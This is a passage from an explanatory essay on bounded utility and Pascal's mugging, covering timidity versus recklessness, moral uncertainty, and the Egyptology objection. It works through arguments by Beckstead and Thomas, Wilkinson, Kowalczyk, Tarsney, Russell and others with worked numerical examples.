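A limit of 10^80 is also too high if the mugger's story is realistic. In the dialogue *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, a new mugger meets a descendant of Pascal who is impartial and has unbounded utility. He asks how long the Earth can sustain human life and hands over some academic work on humanity's long-term future. He can base his offer on the size of that future, without claiming magical powers or using a number written in arrow notation. Suppose an agent thinks that giving a stranger its wallet has a 10^-20 chance of securing a future of 10^80 lives. With C at 10^80, that future has a utility of half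 of C, so the chance is worth 5 × 10^59 lives. The agent would need a limit of no more than about 10^20 to avoid giving up a single life for it.

Yudkowsky does not think numbers of this size create the same difficulty. He argues in *Pascal's Muggle* that because people alive today may influence a vast future, they should expect to find many opportunities to affect it with reasonable probability, and need not rely on tiny chances. If he is right, the agent will usually have a better use for its money. But both options would be ways to affect the distant future, and the agent would still put either one ahead of saving a life today.

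### Uncertainty about the limit

An agent might accept that utility has a limit without being sure what the limit is. In the 2007 thread, one participant observed that a maximum disutility would solve the problem. Another replied that nobody is entitled to assume a maximum, even with an apparent proof, because the proof could be wrong.

Suppose the agent is certain that there is a limit, and has a credence of 1/2 that it is 4 lives, 1/4 that it is 16, 1/8 that it is 64, and so on. In general, it has a credence of 2^-k in a limit of 4^k. The credences add up to 1, but the expected limit is

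½ × 4 + ¼ × 16 + ⅛ × 64 + … = 2 + 4 + 8 + …,

which is infinite. If the agent averages the corresponding utility functions, an outcome with total welfare W gets an expected utility of

Σ 2^-k × 4^k·W/(W + 4^k).

This is finite for every W, but for large W it is about 2.3 times the square root of W, so it has no upper limit. The agent is therefore reckless, even though every utility function it considers possible is bounded. At a probability of 10^-16, a mugger could persuade it to give up one life by offering to save about 1.5 × 10^31 lives.

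The expected limit is finite if the credences fall faster than the limits rise, or if the agent considers only a finite number of limits. But the highest limit can still account for almost all of the expected limit. An agent that is 99% confident in a limit of 10^10 and gives the remaining 1% to 10^80 has an expected limit of about 10^78.

Beckstead and Thomas prove a more general result about uncertainty between moral theories. They assume that each theory the agent takes seriously ranks gambles by expected utility, and that the agent's own preferences do so too. They also assume that if every theory ranks one gamble at least as high as another, the agent does not prefer the other, and that if at least one theory also ranks the first gamble strictly higher, the agent prefers it. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum,

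u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

with every weight positive. If all the theories agree that larger payoffs are better, and even one of them has unbounded utility, then u is unbounded. An agent that is almost certain that utility is bounded must therefore still be reckless, unless it gives no credence at all to any theory without a bound.

Some people would reply that the theories should be put on a common scale before the agent averages them, so that larger numbers do not give a theory more influence. This works if all the theories have bounded utility. In the example with limits of 4, 16 and 64, the agent can divide each utility function by its own limit, so that each function and their average run from 0 to 1. However, the low limits then have the most influence on the average. One life is worth about 0.117 on the new scale, so the effective limit is about 8.6 lives. The agent would refuse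 to give up one life for a 10% chance of saving everyone else.

The infinite limit came from a different common scale, on which saving one life has roughly the same value under every theory with a high limit. Both scales seem natural, and the choice between them determines whether the agent pays the mugger or becomes absurdly cautious.

A common scale helps even less with a theory that has no bound. Dividing an unbounded utility function by a positive number leaves it unbounded, so no such number can make it fit between 0 and 1. Beckstead and Thomas's result therefore holds for any positive weights, and they can leave open how the theories' units compare. The agent could instead transform the function f into f/(f + 1), but that would rank gambles differently, so the agent would be replacing the reckless theory with a cautious one.

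Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge that their result could be a reason not to handle moral uncertainty with expected utility theory. They mention Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman's proposal that people should follow the theory they find most credible. In the example above, this would mean acting as if the limit were 4 lives, the only limit with a credence as high as 1/2.

The agent could also average the theories and then apply a ceiling to the result, treating the ceiling as an attitude to risk instead of a claim about value. Its utility would then be bounded whatever the theories implied. But it would sometimes reject a gamble that is better according to every theory it takes seriously. If every theory ranked an even chance of 99 units above 9 units for certain, an agent that maximised the expectation of f/(f + 1), where f is the averaged value, would take the 9.

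## Refusing enormous gains to avoid a small risk

An agent whose utility has a low enough limit can ignore Pascal's muggers, but it also turns down some bets that look excellent. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a story about a dying woman. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives her 10 years with a probability of 0.999 and nothing otherwise. He then offers 100 years at about 0.998, 1,000 years at about 0.997, and so on. Every trade multiplies the years by 10 and cuts the probability by only 0.1%, so each ticket looks much better than the last. After 50,000 trades, her ticket offers 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and she dies that night. As Kosonen points out, she could have had ten billion years at a probability above 0.99.

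### Why every theory faces the problem

If the woman refuses one of these trades no matter how many years the devil adds, she is timid. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if, however strictly one defines "slightly", there are a finite payoff x and two positive probabilities p and q, with q slightly lower than p, such that x at probability p is no worse than any finite payoff at probability q.

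They prove that a theory must be timid or reckless if it is transitive, meaning that whenever it ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it also ranks X above Z:

1. Suppose a theory is not timid. Then on some definition of a slight fall in probability, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for it. Let a fall of 0.1% count as slight.
2. Start with any payoff x for certain. Some payoff x₁ at probability 0.999 is better, some payoff x₂ at 0.999² is better still, and so on.
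3. Because 0.999ⁿ shrinks towards zero, a finite number of steps leads to any positive probability p, if the last cut is made smaller where necessary.
4. By transitivity, the final payoff at probability p is better than x for certain. This works for every x and every p, so the theory is reckless.

Utility does not appear in the proof, so replacing expected utility theory with another transitive theory does not avoid the choice. Larry Temkin has written at length about giving up transitivity, but Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give it up.

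### When the agent stops trading

Under expected utility theory, a bounded utility function makes an agent timid. Let C be one million, and let W be the number of lives saved. Saving a billion lives for certain then has a utility of

U = 10^6 × 10^9/(10^9 + 10^6) ≈ 999,001.

At a probability of 0.999, the expected utility is below 0.999 × 10^6 = 999,000, however many lives are at stake. The agent therefore prefers saving a billion people for certain to a 99.9% chance of saving any number of people.

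The same function shows where the agent would stop trading with the devil, if W counts happy years instead. It accepts ten times as many years at a 0.1% lower probability when

0.999 × 10W/(10W + C) > W/(W + C), which simplifies to W < 899C.

When C is a million years, the agent makes nine trades and stops with a 99.1% chance of getting a billion years. Each tenfold increase in C allows one more trade. Even if C were 10^80 years, the agent would stop after 83 trades, with a 92% chance of success. Stopping at such a point seems better than refusing the devil's first offer or accepting his last.

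The effect of a cap on the number of persons depends on the prize. If the prize is more years for one person, and welfare is proportional to years, V grows tenfold with every trade. If the prize is new people with a welfare of 1, V equals U. If the prize is saving people from a fixed population, those who die still count as members of that population, so V is proportional to the number saved.

| What each trade multiplies by ten | Bounded total, C = 10^6 | Number cap, C = 10^6 |
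|---|---|---|
| Happy years for one person | Stops after 9 trades | Makes all 50,000 |
| New people with a welfare of 1 | Stops after 9 trades | Stops after 9 trades |
| People rescued from a large enough fixed population | Stops after 9 trades | Makes all 50,000 |

In *Summary*, a short account of Beckstead and Thomas's argument, Francis finds timidity easier to accept about one's own life than about other people's. Someone might reasonably turn down a chance to live ten times as long because it is slightly riskier. But a ticket that saves ten times as many lives at almost the same probability raises the expected number saved almost tenfold, and Francis thinks taking it is clearly better. The number cap gives the same verdict on rescues, but it is reckless about a single life, where caution seems most reasonable. The bounded total is timid in both cases.

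### Small losses that outweigh vast gains

Beckstead and Thomas try to show that timidity is worse than it first appears. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone changes the prize so that it saves 10,000 lives but has a 1% chance of failing, in which case it still saves 999. A second change makes these numbers 100,000 and 998. After 1,000 such changes, the prize saves 10^1003 lives if it works and none if it fails. Each change multiplies the number of lives saved by ten, except in an outcome with a probability of 0.001, where one fewer life is saved. If every change is an improvement, then a 0.099 chance of saving 10^1003 lives is better than a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000.

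An agent that maximises U with C at one million accepts eleven of these changes and rejects the twelfth. The twelfth would raise the main prize from 10^14 to 10^15 lives, which adds about 0.0009 to expected utility, while the extra death after a failure subtracts about 0.001. The agent therefore gives up a 9.9% chance of saving another 900 trillion people to avoid a 0.1% chance of one more death. It still ranks the last raffle above the original, because 1,000 lives are far below its ceiling. It would reverse that ranking only if the original prize were at least 99C, or 99 million lives.

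If the raffle creates people with a welfare of 1 instead of saving people, an agent with a number cap also rejects the twelfth change. If it saves people in a fixed population, the agent accepts all 1,000 changes.

Very small probabilities are not essential to the objection. In another example of Beckstead and Thomas's, the outcome depends on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
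| B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10^10 years bring utility close enough to its limit, the extra second of misery outweighs the other 10^80 years, and the agent chooses A. Beckstead and Thomas call this an extreme and implausible degree of risk aversion.

The prize size at which the refusal appears depends on the shape of the function as well as its limit. With C at a million years, U can still rise by about 100 years after the first 10^10 years, so the agent chooses B. But if A offered 10^20 years on heads, U could rise by only about a third of a second beyond that, and the agent would choose A. With a function that levels off faster, the agent would choose A at smaller prizes. An agent that caps only the number of persons always chooses B, because the prize goes to one person. If heads created happy people, it would make the same sort of choice as the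 bounded agent.

### A long shot that a ceiling recommends

Beckstead and Thomas also describe a case in which bounded utility makes an agent pursue a remote possibility. Everyone in a future Utopia has an extremely good life, and historical records describe an equally good past. But historians can't quite rule out that an earlier generation forged the records to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true. Another would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the records are false.

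Suppose 10 billion people are alive, each benefit is worth 0.01 units of welfare, and C is 10 billion. Total welfare across history, W, is 10^15 if the records are true, but past suffering reduces it to 10^10 if they are false. An extra unit of welfare adds about C²/(W + C)² to U, so it adds much more if the past was terrible.

| | Policy for everyone | Policy for a few |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it helps | Almost 1 | One in a million |
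| People it helps | 10 billion | 10 million |
| Total benefit | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Utility per unit of welfare | 10^-10 | 0.25 |
| Gain in expected utility | 0.01 | 0.025 |

The agent chooses the policy that will almost certainly help nobody. If the records are true, the agent considers the world already so good that benefiting everyone alive hardly matters.

A number cap avoids this result if both versions of history contain the same number of people, because a unit of welfare then has the same value in each, and the policy for everyone is about a billion times better. The cap can still distort the choice if the historians are unsure how many people have lived, but the effect is weaker. If 10^15 people have lived according to the records and 10^10 according to the conspiracy theory, a unit of welfare counts 50,000 times more if the theory is true, but that is not enough to make the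 long shot better in this example.

Tarsney (2024) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that no one can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality, because together they conflict with a minimal dominance principle, the principle that any outcome can be made better or worse, and the requirement that "better than" never runs in a circle. Utility that approaches a ceiling and a floor without reaching them is compatible with all three. An agent with such utility must therefore act against some anti-fanatical intuitions, and seems to do so in Utopia. But Tarsney needs more contentious premises to support even a weak version of fanaticism.

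### Wilkinson's case for unbounded utility

Wilkinson argues for fanaticism without assuming that agents should maximise expected value. He begins with a continuum argument that resembles the devil's trades. Saving 10^10 lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one for certain. Saving 10^(10^10) lives with a probability of 0.999999² seems better still, and the series can continue until the probability is as low as one likes. The argument relies on transitivity and on a principle he calls Minimal Trade-Offs. Under this principle, there is some number r below 1 such that a large enough increase in a payoff can always make up for multiplying its probability by r.

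Wilkinson concedes that rejecting Minimal Trade-Offs may seem a minor drawback if it avoids fanaticism, and that bounding utility is one way to do so. He therefore adds an argument from Scale Independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same positive number. For example, someone who prefers a 90% chance of saving two lives to saving one for certain should also prefer a 90% chance of saving two billion to saving one billion for certain.

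An agent that maximises U violates Scale Independence. Suppose C is one million and the agent must choose between creating some number of lives for certain and a 90% chance of creating twice as many. It prefers the gamble when the numbers are small, is indifferent between 4 million lives for certain and a 90% chance of 8 million, and prefers certainty when the numbers are larger. A number cap has the same effect when the gambles create people with a welfare of 1. But the cap preserves Scale Independence when the population is fixed and the payoffs are changes in welfare, because doubling everyone's welfare doubles V.

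Wilkinson accepts that a hundredth apple can be worth less than the first, but he denies that this can be true of units of moral value. A defender of the ceiling can reply that it reflects an attitude to risk, so every life still adds the same value. Wilkinson answers that value has no natural unit, and that if an agent's choices change at 4 million lives, something other than the comparative value of the outcomes must explain why. In the formula for U, the arbitrary constant C explains the change.

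An agent could avoid fanaticism and keep Scale Independence by treating some probability as a threshold. Wilkinson argues that the agent would then be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. A very small payoff with a probability just above the threshold would be no worse than an astronomical payoff with a probability just below it. He considers his remaining arguments stronger, and they concern people whom no one can affect.

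He also thinks intuitions against long shots deserve little trust. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If people often treat a 1% chance as zero, their reluctance to act on a much smaller chance may be the same mistake.

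### Choosing between two islands

Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, defends fanaticism about rescues with an argument that needs no long series of trades. A volcano threatens two islands, and the captain of the only rescue boat has time to visit one. The small island has one inhabitant, whom the captain can certainly save. The large island has four, but there is only a one-in-three chance that the sea will be calm enough to reach it.

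Suppose the captain does not know who is where, and every arrangement of the five people is equally likely. Going to the small island gives each person a 1/5 chance of survival, or 3/15. Going to the large island gives each person a chance of 1/3 × 4/5 = 4/15, so it is the better choice. Since it should not matter which people survive, it is also the better choice when the captain knows where everyone is. If the small island has n people, the large island has m, and the probability of reaching the large island is p, the same reasoning favours the large island whenever p × m is greater than n. For any n and any positive p, a large enough m meets this condition.

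The argument is compatible with each individual ignoring small probabilities when weighing risks and benefits, because everyone in it gets a better chance of the same benefit. It is also compatible with giving strict priority to the worst off. But Kowalczyk acknowledges that its premises contradict one another when infinitely many people might exist, and suggests they need restricting in such cases.

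An agent that maximises U must reject the argument. If the small island is populous enough, the agent goes there even if doing so lowers everybody's chance of survival. Under a number cap, the agent can accept the argument, because the captain's choice does not change the size of the population.

Kowalczyk explains why people are reluctant to accept long shots without appealing to a ceiling. Suppose a reliable expert says that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the estimate could be off by as little as 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved could be anything from 0.25 to 2.25. Even someone who accepts fanaticism should be unsure whether the donation is better than saving one life for certain. This explains hesitation when the expected values are close, but not when a mugger offers so many lives that even the lowest estimate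 is enormous.

### In defence of timidity

A timid agent can still accept every sufficiently small fall in probability in return for a large enough prize. Minimal Trade-Offs requires the same r to work for every payoff, and a bounded utility function violates that requirement. The agent that preferred a certain billion lives to any number at 0.999 would accept a probability of 0.9995 if the prize were a little over two billion. As the agent's utility approaches its upper bound, it accepts only smaller and smaller falls, so a series of favourable trades cannot reduce its chance of success to almost nothing.

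This answer does not make the rejected bets look unattractive, but there are reasons to doubt intuitions about them. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that people may find recklessness absurd only because they cannot comprehend arbitrarily large payoffs. The same doubt applies to their coin toss, where the extra prize is almost 10^80 years. When C is large, all of the agent's strange choices involve numbers far outside ordinary experience. If C is 10 billion and only the lives saved are counted, the utility of saving up to 100 million lives is within about 1% of the number saved. Wilkinson's evidence about jurors and patients doesn't count against such an agent either, because the agent gives a 1% risk its full weight.

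However, the doubt doesn't apply equally to every part of the raffle example. People can judge, without picturing 10^15 people, that a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many is worth a 0.1% chance of one more death. The defender has to say that this judgement is reliable for thousands or millions of lives but fails at some larger number. That claim could be true, but it is hard to support independently.

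Ignoring small probabilities does not provide an easier answer. The 2025 forum essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes that an agent facing the devil's trades should ignore each slight fall in its probability of success, but refuse any trade that would take that probability below a threshold. If the threshold is one in a million and the agent otherwise maximises expected years, it will make about 13,800 trades before it stops. Its chance of surviving will then be barely more than one in a million, compared with 92% for the agent whose utility levels off at 10^80 years.

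The strongest support for timidity comes from the consequences of recklessness. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, defends a moderate view against the continuum argument and the other recent arguments for fanaticism. Recklessness has dominance problems, and it also ranks any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite good. Barrett argues that a reckless agent would therefore constantly look for tiny differences in the probability of infinite value, because it could not assume that they cancel out exactly.

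Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants can use their resources to build an excellent but finite society, or to keep looking for a way to produce infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably use nearly everything on the search, even as each failure makes success less likely. A ceiling on total utility allows them to build the society instead. If they only cap the number of persons that count, they could stop searching for ways to create infinitely many people with ordinary lives, but they would still give up the society for a tiny chance of making one person's life infinitely good.

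## Dependence on people no one can affect

When utility levels off as the world gets better, the value of a new improvement depends on how good the world already is. Happy lives in ancient Egypt or a distant galaxy bring utility closer to its upper bound, so an improvement made today adds less. Beckstead and Thomas object that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could not be trivial just because a lot of good things happened in remote galaxies long ago. Separability is the principle that a choice's background population, the people whose existence and welfare it cannot affect, makes no difference to which option is better. In the 1980s Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit used ancient Egypt to make a similar objection to the average principle, which philosophers still call the Egyptology objection.

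### When the background changes a ranking

If background welfare makes everything count for less by the same factor, the ranking of options doesn't change. With U = C·W/(W + C) and a background welfare of 99C, each extra unit of welfare counts for one ten-thousandth of what it would in an empty universe. This reduction applies equally to bednets, hospitals and five-dollar bills, so they stay in the same order.

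The shrinkage matters if part of the agent's utility doesn't shrink. Temkin and Cowen's scoring system limits only the points for welfare, so a happy ancient Egypt would make additional welfare count for less relative to beauty, and could lead the agent to choose cathedrals over bednets. The shrinkage also matters when one payoff is so much larger than the other that utility levels off noticeably between them.

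Beckstead and Thomas give an example of unequal stakes. An agent can create people in our galaxy but has no influence on another galaxy, where n people will exist with probability p and nobody otherwise. It can choose a small gamble, which creates n people here with probability q, or a large gamble, which creates N people here with probability p. If p is a trillion times q and N is a trillion times n, the large gamble seems far better. But it succeeds only if the other galaxy is inhabited, while the small gamble succeeds only if that galaxy is empty.

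| People in both galaxies | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gamble | n | 0 | 0 |
| Small gamble | n | n | 0 |
| Large gamble | n + N | 0 | 0 |

In total, the small gamble gives n people with probability p + q, and the large one gives n + N people with the slightly lower probability p. A timid agent refuses some such trades, however large N is. If every life has a welfare of 1, the large gamble can add at most p × C²/(n + C) to expected U, while the small one adds q × C·n/(n + C). The small gamble is therefore better whenever n is at least C·p/q, which is 10^22 people if C is 10 billion. If the other galaxy were certain to be empty, the same agent would choose the large gamble. A number cap leads to the same choices, because V equals U when every life has a welfare of 1.

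### A larger background weakens the protection

The example depends on a coincidence between two galaxies. A background population that certainly exists causes a more serious problem, because it weakens the agent's protection against muggers. Suppose n people with a welfare of 1 live beyond the agent's reach.

1. One more life of welfare 1 raises U by C(n + 1)/(n + 1 + C) − C·n/(n + C), which simplifies to C²/((n + C)(n + C + 1)).
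2. Any number of further lives raises U by less than C − C·n/(n + C), which is C²/(n + C).
3. Dividing the second amount by the first gives n + C + 1.

The most a mugger can offer is therefore worth about n + C times as much as one more life, compared with about C times in an empty universe. More generally, adding welfare x to the background raises U by C²·x/((n + C)(n + C + x)). For every x, this is the same multiple of what x would add in an empty universe if the agent's constant were n + C instead of C. So as long as total welfare stays above zero, background welfare affects the agent's choices in the same way as an equal increase in C.

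In the first example of a mugging, C was 10 billion, the threat had a probability of 10^-16, and the agent would have paid five dollars only if C had been above about 25 trillion. A background of 25 trillion good lives would also lead the agent to pay. The 100 billion or so humans who have ever lived are too few to change the decision, but there may have been enough other animals to do so. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have died since the dinosaurs went extinct, assuming 100 billion wild mammals at any time, a tenth of which die each year, for 66 million years. If the average mammal's life had even one ten-thousandth of the welfare of a good human life, those mammals would count as much as 66 trillion good human lives, and the agent would pay.

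A good background makes the agent even more vulnerable to threats, because each life then adds very little to utility while the possible drop to the floor is larger. Suppose the function is U = C·W/(|W| + C) and the background contains n good lives. A mugger can threaten to create enough misery to push U from C·n/(n + C) almost to −C, a loss equal to the value of about (2n + C)(n + C)/C additional good lives. With n at 10 trillion and C at 10 billion, that is about 2 × 10^16 lives. At a probability of 10^-16, the agent would give up about two lives to avert the threat, but only a thousandth of a life for the best possible offer.

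### A curve that ignores the background

A different curve solves the problem with offers. Let

U = C·(1 − e^(−W/C)).

This function also starts at zero, rises almost one for one at first, and stays below C. With background welfare n, adding x raises it by

C·e^(−n/C) × (1 − e^(−x/C)).

The background appears only in the factor e^(−n/C), which is the same for every x, so an unlimited payoff is worth about C times as much as one more life regardless of what happened in Egypt.

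Uncertainty about the background makes no difference either, if the background is independent of the payoffs. For a payoff X and a background B, the expectation of e^(−(X + B)/C) is then the expectation of e^(−X/C) times the expectation of e^(−B/C). Every option shares the second factor, so it doesn't affect their ranking, provided it is finite. But in the two-galaxy case the payoffs and the background are correlated, and this curve does worse than the first one. It levels off so quickly that it ranks the small gamble higher once n reaches about 28C, or 280 billion people.

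Its greatest weakness is that U has no lower bound. Below zero, each extra unit of misery lowers U by more than the last. If C is 10 billion and the probability that a mugger will carry out a threat is 10^-16, the mugger can extract five dollars by threatening to create about 78 billion people with a welfare of −1. An agent that added up welfare would not pay until the mugger threatened to create 25 trillion such people.

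No other choice of curve avoids this trade-off:

1. Two utility functions rank all gambles the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. If adding a background a never changes a ranking, then u(x + a) = k(a)·u(x) + l(a), where k(a) and l(a) depend only on a.
2. The slope of u at x + a is therefore k(a) times its slope at x. Moving along the curve by a given distance always multiplies the slope by the same factor.
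3. Only a constant slope, or one that grows or shrinks exponentially, behaves like this.

The argument assumes that u is differentiable, but a longer proof needs only continuity. Linear and exponential functions are the only continuous increasing functions that make an agent's choices independent of the welfare of people it cannot affect. Linear functions are unbounded in both directions, and exponential functions are bounded on only one side. An agent whose utility is such a function of total welfare therefore cannot ignore people it cannot affect if its utility is bounded both above and below.

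*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) proves a related result without assuming all of expected utility theory. Two of his premises are that a known background never changes a ranking, and that a large enough change far away can always make up for a change nearby, which he calls Compensation. With some standard assumptions about choice under risk, these imply that an agent must be reckless about gains or about losses.

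### The number cap in a crowded universe

Under a number cap, by contrast, the background matters only when the agent can change how many people exist or is unsure how many there are. When the number is fixed, V is proportional to total welfare, so the welfare of the ancient Egyptians adds the same amount to the value of every option.

Tarsney and Thomas work out what happens when the background is very large. They compare the average principle with critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed level c from each person's welfare and adds up the results. Let the background be n people whose average welfare is c, and let the agent add k people. The average welfare of everyone is then

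c + (total of the k people's welfare − k·c)/(n + k).

The numerator of the fraction is the value that critical-level utilitarianism assigns to the new people. If n is much larger than k for every option, the denominator hardly varies between options, and the option with the largest numerator ranks highest. The average principle therefore ranks the options as critical-level utilitarianism does when the critical level is the background's average welfare.

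Their second theorem extends this to variable-value views, including Hurka's broader version, which first applies a smoothly increasing function to average welfare. The theorem assumes that populations are finite and that only the number of people at each welfare level matters. Under these assumptions, if critical-level utilitarianism ranks one of two options higher, a variable-value view does too once the background population is large enough. As the background grows, the two views also converge on how much better one option is than another, so they generally rank gambles with finitely many outcomes the same way by expected value. Tarsney and Thomas cannot say in general how large the background has to be, because a variable-value view can stay close to the total principle for populations of any size.

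Under the smooth number cap, V is C times the average welfare after adding C imaginary people with a welfare of 0, so the imaginary people can be treated as part of the background. The critical level is then n·c/(n + C), and the number of new people counts almost in full until it is comparable to n + C.

A large background population can undo the cap's protection. If n is the size of the background, c its average welfare and C the cap, creating unlimited people with welfare w is worth at most n·(w − c) + C·w units of welfare for people who already exist. If the background is as happy as the promised people, the first term is zero and the limit is still C·w. But if the background is past mammals with an average welfare of 0, n·w dominates. With 6.6 × 10^17 mammals, C at 10 billion and w at 1, a 10^-16 chance of unlimited new people is worth about 66 lives. The agent is still not reckless about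 numbers, because the limit is finite for any given background, but the limit is far too high to stop the mugger.

Tarsney and Thomas also apply their results to the survival of humanity. In their example, 10 billion people have an average welfare of 1, and there is an even chance of a catastrophe that would prevent the existence of 10^17 future people with a welfare of 2. Without a background population, the average principle implies that each present person should sacrifice two billionths of a unit of welfare to reduce the risk by one in a billion. With a background of 10^13 individuals at an average welfare of 0, the sacrifice rises to four millionths of a unit. With 10^20 it is 0.02, almost exactly what critical-level utilitarianism recommends.

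The background also brings back something close to the repugnant conclusion. Suppose 10^20 animals have lived with an average welfare of 0, and C is 10 billion. Adding 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 raises V by about 100, while adding 10 trillion people with a welfare of 1 raises it by about 1,000. Tarsney and Thomas call this Repugnant Addition. If the background instead had high average welfare, adding enough people with lives barely worth living would be worse than adding people with terrible lives.

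### Trying to shrink the background

Defenders of the number cap could give simple animals less weight. Tarsney and Thomas consider Shelly Kagan's suggestion that a mouse might count for a fiftieth of a person, which still leaves the equivalent of about 10^16 people. Weighting animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces the figure to about 10^13, still a thousand times the present human population.

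Another response is to count only people in the agent's causal future, the part of the universe that its actions could in principle reach. This excludes the people of ancient Egypt. Tarsney and Thomas reply that the reason to make the world better is that it would be better, and it is hard to see why improving only one's own future should count if the world as a whole gets worse. The restriction also doesn't fully remove the dependence, because most choices will not affect most of the wild animals born in the next century, even though those animals are in the agent's causal future.

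They also show that two agents who follow this rule can interfere with each other. Anna and Bo both maximise average welfare in their own futures. Anna first creates either a person with a welfare of 0, who will die before Bo chooses, or a person with a welfare of −1, who will live later. Bo then creates either three people with a welfare of 5 each or one person with a welfare of 6.

If Anna creates the person at 0, Bo ignores that life and creates one person at 6 rather than three at 5, because 6 is the higher average. Anna counts both lives, so her average is 3. If she creates the miserable person instead, Bo has to count that life too. Adding three people at 5 then gives an average of 3.5, while adding one person at 6 gives 2.5, so Bo creates the three. Anna prefers an average of 3.5 to one of 3, so she creates the miserable person. Both of them would have preferred the person at 0 followed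 by three people at 5.

### The Egyptology argument for fanaticism

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2024) turns the objection into an argument that agents ought to be fanatical. The simplest version uses the case of the two galaxies, with ancient Egypt in place of the distant galaxy. The large gamble is better than the small one when nothing else is at stake. If separability is true, adding the Egyptians cannot change that. The agent must then accept a slightly lower probability in return for a large enough gain, and a series of such trades leads to fanaticism.

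Russell replies that separability itself conflicts with stochastic dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some. In Wilkinson's simple version of the conflict, the St Petersburg game produces happy lives instead of money. Gamble H yields the game's outcome if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and gamble T does the reverse. They offer the same prizes at the same probabilities, so they are equally good.

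Suppose people in a distant galaxy also play H, with the same coin and the same prizes. Separability implies that adding this background to both H and T leaves them equally good.

| Total lives | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H here and H there | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| T here and H there | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The probabilities of all larger totals also match, so the only difference is that T gives 2 lives where H gives none. T is therefore better, and separability is false if only the number of lives matters.

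Beckstead and Thomas allow that modest violations of separability might be acceptable and object only to dramatic ones, like the preference for the small gamble. Russell points out that restricting the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes would avoid the contradiction and still support their argument. But he doubts that anyone could justify the restriction. If distant people are irrelevant because no one can affect them, it should not matter how many outcomes their gamble has. And once an agent knows that distant events sometimes matter, its intuition that they can't is weaker evidence in other cases.

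Wilkinson proposes a different restriction, applying separability only when the background is statistically independent of the agent's options, as welfare in ancient Egypt usually is. His reason is that in the contradiction, the same coin determines the outcome in both galaxies, so adding H to H doubles a bet while adding H to T hedges it. The restricted principle still supports a new argument, which compares saving one life for certain with a 10^-16 chance of saving a vast number. The agent in this argument is extremely unsure about background welfare, which might be hugely positive or hugely negative.

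Wilkinson gives the background a bell-like distribution with fat tails, whose width is at least the value of the sure payoff divided by the probability of the risky one, here 10^16 lives. Saving one life then lowers the chance that total welfare falls below any given level by at most about one part in 10^16. The risky option lowers it by almost exactly that fraction at low levels, and by clearly more at high levels because its prize is enormous. If the background is wide enough and the prize large enough, the risky option lowers the chance more at every level, so stochastic dominance ranks it higher. By the restricted principle, it must also rank higher without the background.

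This is a problem for a bounded agent even if it rejects separability. Every agent that maximises the expectation of an increasing utility function obeys stochastic dominance, as long as the expectations are finite. So with this background, an agent whose utility has both a ceiling and a floor must give up the life for the long shot. Uncertainty of this size is plausible. If 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived, not knowing whether their average welfare was 0.1 or −0.1 leaves their total welfare uncertain by more than 10^17. But the argument also requires the tails of the background distribution to have the right shape, and no one has measured them.

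The exponential curve cannot rank the options in such a case, because its utility falls so steeply below zero that both have an expected utility of minus infinity. When the background has thinner tails, the curve satisfies Wilkinson's restricted principle and still has a ceiling. The argument for fanaticism therefore depends on applying the principle to very fat-tailed backgrounds. Wilkinson also accepts that his principle and stochastic dominance together imply almost all the verdicts of expected value theory. This leaves almost no room for risk aversion, so anyone who finds some risk aversion reasonable has reason to doubt the principle.

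### Learning about the past

Wilkinson's earlier defence of fanaticism included a related argument about the Indus Valley, whose ancient history is even less certain than Egypt's. Wilkinson describes an agent that rejects fanaticism but insists that a known background never matters. While the agent is unsure about the Indus Valley, stochastic dominance requires it to choose the long shot. But it knows that it would not rank the long shot higher after years of research, whatever the research revealed. Wilkinson considers it absurd to reject a judgement that one is certain to reach after learning more.

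Russell shows that fanatical agents have the same problem, for the same reason Lin did with her two St Petersburg tickets. Whatever prize one ticket turns out to have won is worth less than a ticket that is still undecided. So the principle Wilkinson uses against moderate agents also counts against his own conclusion.

An agent that maximises the expectation of a bounded function of total welfare avoids this problem, because its present ranking is an average of the rankings it might have after learning more. However, its decisions can depend on how many good lives the background contains. If it doesn't know whether there are more than 25 trillion, it should consider paying for research before deciding whether to give a mugger five dollars.

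Russell describes another bounded agent, which adds together one bounded function for what happens nearby and another for what happens far away. The distant part is then the same for every option, so this agent fully satisfies separability, but it violates Compensation. If each of two galaxies has its own ceiling C, then C good lives in each are worth C/2 + C/2 = C, but moving everyone to one galaxy reduces the value to 2C/3, although nobody is worse off. The agent also has to decide where one region ends and another begins. If it gives every galaxy a separate ceiling, a mugger can get around the ceilings by offering more galaxies.

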